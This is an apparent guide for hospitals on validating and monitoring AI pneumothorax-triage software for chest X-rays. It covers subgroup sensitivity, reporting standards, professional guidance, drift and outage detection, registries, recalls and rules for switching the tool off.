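A hospital should report sensitivity separately for several groups of cases. New pneumothoraces without a drain matter most, because networks can learn to recognise the drain instead of the pneumothorax. Wang and colleagues excluded films with drains from their study, and they mention an earlier study in which about half of the films with a pneumothorax showed a drain. Excluding these films removes the shortcut but leaves the software untested on patients with drains, so a hospital should include them as a separate group.

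Sensitivity for large pneumothoraces needs to be measured separately because small ones can outnumber them and dominate the average. If 0.3% of films show a large pneumothorax, finding 203 cases would require nearly 68,000 consecutive films, or about six years in a unit that takes 30 a day, so the cases have to come from past films. Sensitivity in ventilated patients also needs to be measured separately because a missed pneumothorax is more likely to become a tension pneumothorax in these patients.

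Cases with air confined to the lower chest are even harder to collect. In Tokyo, 13 of 114 pneumothoraces lay entirely below the hilum. At that rate, a hospital would need about 440 pneumothoraces to find 50 such cases. Supine films with a deep sulcus sign are a good place to start looking.

The tool needs testing on each X-ray machine because manufacturers process images differently, but a good result on one machine proves little if it is based on few cases. Kwong and colleagues report a sensitivity of 100% on images from Samsung ultrasound machines, with a confidence interval of 100 to 100%, but the second silent trial included only 17 obstructed kidneys scanned on those machines. Even if all 17 were independent, the true sensitivity could be as low as 80%.

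If a group is too small for a useful estimate, staff should say so and give the raw count, such as "found 6 of 7", rather than "86%", which doesn't show how small the group is.

### What STARD-AI and DECIDE-AI require

Reporting standards list what researchers should disclose about a study. A hospital can use them to judge a manufacturer's evidence or plan its own test, but they don't set a minimum level of performance.

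*The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence* (Sounderajah, Guni and colleagues, September 2025) has 40 numbered items. Researchers have to explain why they chose their reference standard and state whether the people who applied it knew the software's result. They also have to report whether they fixed the threshold in advance, how they handled missing or indeterminate results, how they determined the sample size, and how severe the disease was among the cases. Another item covers the time between the test and the reference standard, and any treatment in between, such as a drain inserted before the CT.

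A study can include the checklist and still be incomplete. One published copy of *The STARD-AI (Standards for Reporting of Diagnostic accuracy-Artificial Intelligence) checklist*, for a study of acoustic recordings, has blank entries for sample size and for error and fairness analysis.

The 2022 reporting guideline DECIDE-AI covers the next stage, when a few clinicians start using the tool on real patients. It has 17 items specific to AI and ten general ones. Researchers who follow it report who the users were and how they were trained, how the tool fitted into their work, how often they agreed with it, what errors and harms occurred, and whether anyone changed the software during the study. A silent trial cannot supply this information because clinicians don't see the output. A hospital therefore needs a short supervised period with a small group of users before the whole unit starts using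 the tool.

### What professional bodies advise

The American College of Radiology (2026) announced that its Council had approved a practice parameter for imaging AI, which the College wrote with the Society for Imaging Informatics in Medicine (SIIM). The College's parameters usually take effect on 1 October of the year in which the Council approves them.

The American College of Radiology's *ACR-SIIM Practice Parameter for Imaging Artificial Intelligence (AI)* recommends that every practice have a governance group with at least one physician who is qualified to use the tool. The clinician who proposes a product should not belong to the group, and the product's manufacturer should not take part in the discussion. Local experts should test the product on local data, using measures agreed beforehand and adapted to the relevant patient groups. The practice should also record each tool's version,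 intended purpose and test results.

The parameter sets no minimum sensitivity or minimum number of cases, so a practice could comply by running a test too small to detect a serious fault. The College describes the parameter as an educational tool, not a legal standard of care, but adds that practices and their physicians are ultimately responsible and liable for the care they give.

The College recommends that only clinicians who can interpret the images without AI use these tools, and it advises against communicating the output before such a clinician has reviewed it. This fits poorly with some plans for intensive care, because it would rule out sending unreviewed flags to bedside nurses. The College's caution is understandable, since people who cannot read the film cannot recognise a false alarm or a miss. But in GE's reader study, nurse practitioners and other non-radiologists gained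 most from the software, and in a unit where no radiologist is available at night, following the advice may mean that nobody sees the flag until morning.

Intensive care bodies have given more general advice. FICM wants a unit to check a tool's clearance and intended purpose, appraise the published evidence, evaluate safety and efficacy locally, and have enough in-house expertise to audit the tool in use. It also recommends that units use large language models for medical purposes only within a cleared medical device or in ethically approved research, which would exclude uploading a chest film to an ordinary chatbot.

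*Implementing Artificial Intelligence in Critical Care Medicine* (Cecconi, Greco and colleagues, 2025) reports the consensus of 22 experts, who call for prospective validation across varied intensive care populations and for professional societies to write guidelines on validating clinical AI. Small units may need to share test films to follow this advice, since few could collect 200 new pneumothoraces on their own.

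### Deciding

Before the silent trial starts, the governance group should agree what it will do about each possible result. Otherwise a hospital that has already paid for the software will be tempted to explain away a bad one. If the tool fails, the hospital can reject it, restrict it to patients in whom it worked, or ask the manufacturer to change it and then repeat the test on new films.

The criteria below are invented for illustration and are not a standard. They assume a triage tool for pneumothorax in a unit that takes 30 films a day, with a radiologist reading every unflagged film within four hours. The last row applies to a separate tool that grades oedema.

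| What staff measure | Example limit | If the tool fails |
|---|---|---|
| Large new pneumothorax, ventilated patient, no drain | At most 11 missed in 203 cases | Do not go live |
| Small new pneumothorax, no drain | At least 50 found in 100 cases | Do not go live without a shorter limit on reading unflagged films |
| Air only in the lower chest | At least 25 found in 50 cases | Tell staff to use ultrasound or CT if they suspect air there |
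| Lung that collapses again with a drain in place | At least 40 found in 50 cases | Warn staff not to rely on the tool for patients with drains |
| Each X-ray machine | At most 3 large pneumothoraces missed in 30 cases | Leave that machine out until the manufacturer finds the cause |
| False alarms in the silent trial | No more than two a day on average | Raise the threshold and repeat the test on new films |
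| Films analysed within five minutes | At least 98%, counting rejected films as failures | Repair the connection and repeat the silent trial |
| Oedema grades wrong by two steps or more | At most 10 too high and 10 too low in 500 films | Do not show the grade to treating doctors |

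## Watching the tool after it goes live

Staff notice false alarms because each one makes somebody open a film and find nothing wrong. A miss raises no alert, and nobody reviews unflagged films to check the software. A radiologist who finds a pneumothorax on such a film reports it and phones the ward, usually without recording that the software missed it. Most complaints will therefore be about false alarms, and a hospital that adjusts the alert threshold in response is likely to raise it and miss more cases.

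### Finding the misses

The cheapest method is to compare the software's output with the final report for every film. If the report describes a new pneumothorax and the software did not flag it, the hospital can automatically count a miss. This method does not detect cases that the radiologist also missed.

Staff should count these misses directly, because they barely affect overall agreement between the software and the reports. In the hypothetical unit with 100 new pneumothoraces on 10,000 films, the software classifies 94.0% of films correctly. If it missed every pneumothorax but raised the same false alarms, it would still classify 93.4% correctly.

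Some pneumothoraces that both the software and the doctors missed are discovered later. Each week, staff can list the patients who had a drain inserted for a pneumothorax or a CT scan that showed one, and check whether the software flagged the last X-ray before the drain or scan. A doctor then has to review any unflagged X-ray, because the air may have appeared after it was taken. The search takes little time and finds many of the misses that affected treatment, but not small pneumothoraces that healed unnoticed.

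A random audit can find those too, if they are visible on the film. The British paper *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* suggests having radiologists read a random selection of the films the software called normal. A hospital can do the same with unflagged films, using a second reader who has not seen the first report.

A small audit catches very few misses, however. In the hypothetical unit, 40 of the 9,376 unflagged films show a pneumothorax, or 0.43%. If a radiologist re-reads 100 of them a month and recognises every pneumothorax, the chance of finding at least one miss in a given month is

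1 − (1 − 0.0043)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 35%

If the software's sensitivity halved, from 60% to 30%, that chance would rise only to about 53%. Over a year, the audit would find about nine misses instead of five. Unchanged software would produce nine or more misses by chance in about one year in 13. Even a year of auditing might therefore not show whether the software had become worse.

### Drift

Drift is a change in patients, machines or software that lowers a tool's accuracy. A new X-ray detector may process images differently, or the unit may admit more patients with emphysema. The standard for a correct answer can also change. If radiologists begin to report traces of air they used to ignore, the software's measured sensitivity falls even though the films look the same.

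Because confirmed diagnoses arrive late, hospitals often look for drift in data that is available immediately. One method uses a neural network to turn each X-ray into a list of numbers, then tests whether recent X-rays differ from older ones. Another compares the software's recent scores with its earlier ones.

*Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?* (Badea, Rotaru and colleagues, 2026) examined whether such alarms indicate a loss of accuracy. The researchers altered 2,000 chest X-rays in 30 ways, for example by blurring or rotating them, and ran them through two public neural networks. The study covered five findings, including oedema but not pneumothorax. Each alarm test compared 200 altered films with 200 reference films, about a week's films for a unit that takes 30 a day. The researchers shuffled the 400 films into two random groups 999 times to see how often chance produced as large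 a difference.

The image alarm went off for 97% of the alterations and the score alarm for 52%. But an image alarm can also respond to a harmless change. It went off in all six tests in which the researchers altered the networks' internal description of the films without changing any score.

A shift in the average predicted probability best indicated how much less accurate the probabilities had become, but one of the image measures best indicated a fall in AUC, so there is a case for monitoring both. The experiment was limited because neither network reached the study's own minimum average AUC of 0.75 on unaltered films, and artificial blur is a poor substitute for a new X-ray machine. Still, Badea and colleagues cite a study of real chest X-rays in which drift monitors also detected changes that had not affected overall performance. A drift alarm is therefore a reason to check the software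 against confirmed diagnoses, not proof that it has become worse.

The flag rate is the easiest number to watch, but it mostly reflects false alarms. In the hypothetical unit, 564 of the 624 flags are false. If the software stopped detecting pneumothoraces, the flag rate would fall only from 6.2% to 5.6%, or from about 13 flags a week to 12. A control chart raises an alarm when a count leaves the range expected by chance, which here would typically be 3 to 23 flags a week. *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* lists studies that used a more sensitive type, the CUSUM chart, which adds up the weekly deviations so that a small but lasting change eventually shows.

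### Checking the quality of incoming films

A drop in image quality can lower the tool's accuracy even if the software and the patients stay the same. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* (Selby, González Solares and colleagues, 2025) describes AutoQC, a free program that standardises chest X-rays and picks out unsuitable ones. The team developed and tested it on 21,862 films, one per patient, from 39 centres in seven countries.

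AutoQC detected only 34.0% of poor-quality films, with a specificity of 96.7%. It did not detect scratches or missing pixels, which were especially common in one test collection. When the researchers excluded films with these faults, its sensitivity was 100% (95% confidence interval 97 to 100%) for problems such as blur, low contrast and large blank borders.

The program also removes printed text, which a network might use as a shortcut. It removed all the text from 88.5% of the films, and another 8.9% had none. In 0.47% of films, it wrongly painted over part of the lungs because of jewellery or metal on clothing. Such errors are rare, but they could erase the faint edge of a pneumothorax, and intensive-care patients often have wires and other metal on the chest.

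Selby and colleagues also found that the description field stored with the images gave the direction of the X-ray beam for only 56.5% of films. In 2.9% of those, it would have led a computer to treat a side view as a frontal one. A hospital that uses this field to choose which films to send to the software could unknowingly leave some out.

The researchers built AutoQC to clean collections of films before developers train models on them, and did not test it as a monitor for software in use. It took about 17 seconds per film on 100 processors and a graphics card. A hospital could still run it on a weekly sample to see whether the share of blurred or badly framed films was rising.

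### Silent technical failures

A film without a flag may look the same to staff whether the software found nothing, rejected the image or never received it, so a doctor may take a rejected film for a clear one. The American College of Radiology therefore encourages manufacturers to show whether the software has analysed or rejected each image, and the reason for any rejection.

Staff may not notice an outage for days. In the hypothetical unit, with 30 films a day and 6.2% of them flagged, about one day in seven passes without a flag even when the software is working. Three such days in a row would be suspicious, because they occur by chance only about 0.3% of the time, but if the software had been down for those three days, it would have failed to analyse about one new pneumothorax. Northwestern's program raised only 78 flags in 11 weeks across 12 hospitals, so a single hospital could lose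 its connection for weeks before anyone noticed the missing flags.

As a better check, a computer can compare the number of chest X-rays taken each day with the number of results the software returned. Staff could also send a stored X-ray of an obvious pneumothorax through the system every morning and confirm that the flag arrives, although this tests the connection and provides little evidence of accuracy.

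The Mayo Clinic found several faults in its imaging programs by counting. *State of the AI* (Cook, Klug and colleagues, 2026) describes how the clinic monitors 17 programs it developed, none of them for chest X-rays. The weekly count for one MRI program dropped to zero because somebody had renamed a type of scan and the computer no longer recognised it. Another program stopped receiving images after a change to the computer system, and the clinic retired it because an alternative was already in use. Before systematic monitoring began in 2024, the clinic often learned of missing results from radiologists.

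A third fault, in a program that outlines arteries in the head and neck, took longer to understand. The program often failed on images from new CT scanners, but each error looked different to the staff who reported it, and only the annual review traced the failures to unusually large images and thin slices. Specialists needed a median of 44 minutes to prepare the outline when the program failed, and 19 minutes when they could start from its version. Mayo's monitoring now raises an alert when images arrive from an unfamiliar scanner model, and a hospital could do the same for a new portable X-ray machine.

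### Software updates

After an update, the software may miss more cases at a threshold that suited the previous version. The American College of Radiology says manufacturers should notify customers before installing a new version. The hospital can then run both versions on the films from its acceptance test and examine every film on which they disagree. Comparing only the two sensitivities is not enough, because the new version might miss the same number of pneumothoraces but more of the large ones. The manufacturer should still not have access to these films.

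Some updates fall under predetermined change control plans, which the FDA authorises in advance. The FDA's *Classification of the Radiological Machine Learning-Based Quantitative Imaging Software* (2026) sets out the rules for one type of product, software that takes measurements from images. The manufacturer must document the planned changes and how it will test them, and assess their risks. The labelling must include a version history and current performance, and explain how users will learn of changes.

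The order arose from a program that measures how well the heart pumps. It does not cover triage tools for pneumothorax, but it might cover software that measures the extent of oedema. Even an authorised change needs a local check, because an update that improves results on the manufacturer's test films could make them worse on one hospital's portable films.

### Assess-AI and the cost of monitoring

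The American College of Radiology (ACR) runs a national AI quality registry, Assess-AI, which it announced in 2024 (*American College of Radiology Launches Landmark Artificial Intelligence Quality Registry*). The registry's list of supported findings includes pneumothorax, pleural effusion and misplaced tubes, but not pulmonary oedema (ACR, 2026).

According to ACR's *Assess-AI FAQs*, the hospital sends the registry the software's results, details of the examination and the patient, and the de-identified text of the radiologist's report. A large language model extracts the finding from the report, and the registry checks whether it matches the software's result. The hospital can then see how its rate of disagreement compares with the national rate and the rates at similar hospitals.

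This comparison could show that a product does unusually badly at one site, though a different mix of patients could have the same effect. If the software and the radiologist miss the same pneumothorax, the registry counts it as agreement. The language model can also misread a report. The comparison becomes more useful as more hospitals join. Radiology Business' undated article *ACR expands programs to help radiology practices integrate and trust AI* counted only four health systems fully live, with dozens more joining.

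Hospitals pay the registry fees and the cost of staff time themselves. The fees range from $1,500 to $12,500, depending on the number of radiologists and imaging sites, plus $500 for first-time registration. In its comments on the exemption petition, ACR (2026) notes that American radiology providers receive no dedicated payment for validating or monitoring AI. Its proposal to make registry participation compulsory for exempt products could have benefited the College itself, because it charges for Assess-AI.

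ACR reports that several radiology societies recommend re-evaluating each tool at least once a year. The hypothetical unit would see about 110 new pneumothoraces in that time, enough to measure a sensitivity of 60% to within about 9 percentage points. A decline smaller than that could go undetected unless hospitals pool their results.

### Adverse-event reports and recalls

US medical device manufacturers must report to the FDA any death or serious injury that their product may have caused, and any malfunction that would be likely to cause one if it recurred. Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*, found 943 such reports from 2010 to 2023 that they could link to AI products. More than 98% concerned fewer than five products, mainly a system that identifies microbes and a blood glucose monitor. One of the FDA's two codes for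 radiology triage software had two reports, and the other had none.

These numbers are not evidence that triage software is safe. A missed pneumothorax is often not a malfunction in the usual sense, because software with a sensitivity of 84% is expected to miss 16% of cases. The treating team may also never learn that the software analysed the film. The reports do not include how often hospitals used each product, so nobody can calculate an error rate from them. A manufacturer with many reports may just be more conscientious about reporting.

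The reports are also incomplete. None of the 943 gave the location of the event, and 73% did not state whether the reporter was a health professional. Two were classified as deaths, but according to both, the product had not caused the death. A detailed report can still alert other hospitals to a specific fault, such as rejected films appearing as clear.

Recalls are somewhat more informative because each involves a problem that somebody decided to correct. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that 43 of 903 AI products had been recalled by the end of August 2024, including 30 of the 692 radiology products. The median time from authorisation to recall was 458 days. Another analysis, described in Radiology Business' *AI-enabled devices lacking validation data prior to FDA clearance*, found that 60 of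 950 had been recalled. Neither analysis gives a separate figure for chest imaging.

Recalls affected 2.1% of software-only products and 12.1% of those that combined software with equipment. Software may be safer, or its faults may be harder to notice than equipment faults. Products with a clinical performance study had fewer recalls than those without one (2.6% against 7.8%), but the evidence for a link was weak after adjustment for other differences.

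Regulators sometimes issue a warning without a recall. *U.S. FDA Warns Not to Use AI-Imaging Stroke Triage Software for Diagnosis* reports such a warning about software that looks for blocked arteries in the brain. The FDA reminded doctors to read unflagged scans as well, and noted that the software's performance in practice may not match the data collected before it went on sale. Both points also apply to pneumothorax software.

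Voluntary reporting may fill some of the gaps. AuntMinnie's *ECRI expands reporting network to track AI errors in patient care* reports that ECRI, an American patient-safety organisation, opened its reporting network to AI errors. In ECRI's survey of 124 safety and quality leaders, nearly a third had encountered an AI output in the past year that they believed was wrong or misleading, though the survey could not capture errors that nobody had noticed.

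### When to switch the tool off

*Digital infrastructures and data interoperability in radiology for prevention* recommends that hospitals assign responsibility for monitoring and agree "stop rules" in advance. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare Administration and Clinical Informatics* describes responses to falling performance that range from reviewing the tool to restricting or withdrawing it, depending on the risk. The American College of Radiology makes the governance group responsible for retiring tools but sets no numerical limit for when to retire one, so each hospital has to choose its own.

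Some faults justify switching the tool off without waiting for statistics. If rejected or unsent films appear as clear, staff cannot trust any unflagged film until someone repairs the fault. It is also a reason to switch the tool off if the manufacturer installs a new version that nobody at the hospital has tested. If the problem affects only one X-ray machine, the hospital can exclude that machine and keep the tool running on the others.

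Missed cases need more judgement, because even good software misses some. If the software detects 97.4% of large pneumothoraces, as in Tokyo, it has about a 4% chance of missing three or more out of 30. The hypothetical unit could therefore review every missed large pneumothorax and suspend the tool after the third within 10,000 films. It should suspend the tool sooner if the first misses have an obvious common cause, such as a new X-ray detector.

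A hospital should also retire a tool that works as designed but no longer helps, for example because nearly all its correct flags are for pneumothoraces the team is already treating.

Switching off a triage tool is safe only if radiologists still read every film promptly. If the hospital has reduced night cover since introducing the tool, it has to restore that cover first or arrange for another doctor to read the films. It also has to tell bedside staff that the tool is off, because they may otherwise take the absence of flags to mean that the tool has found nothing.
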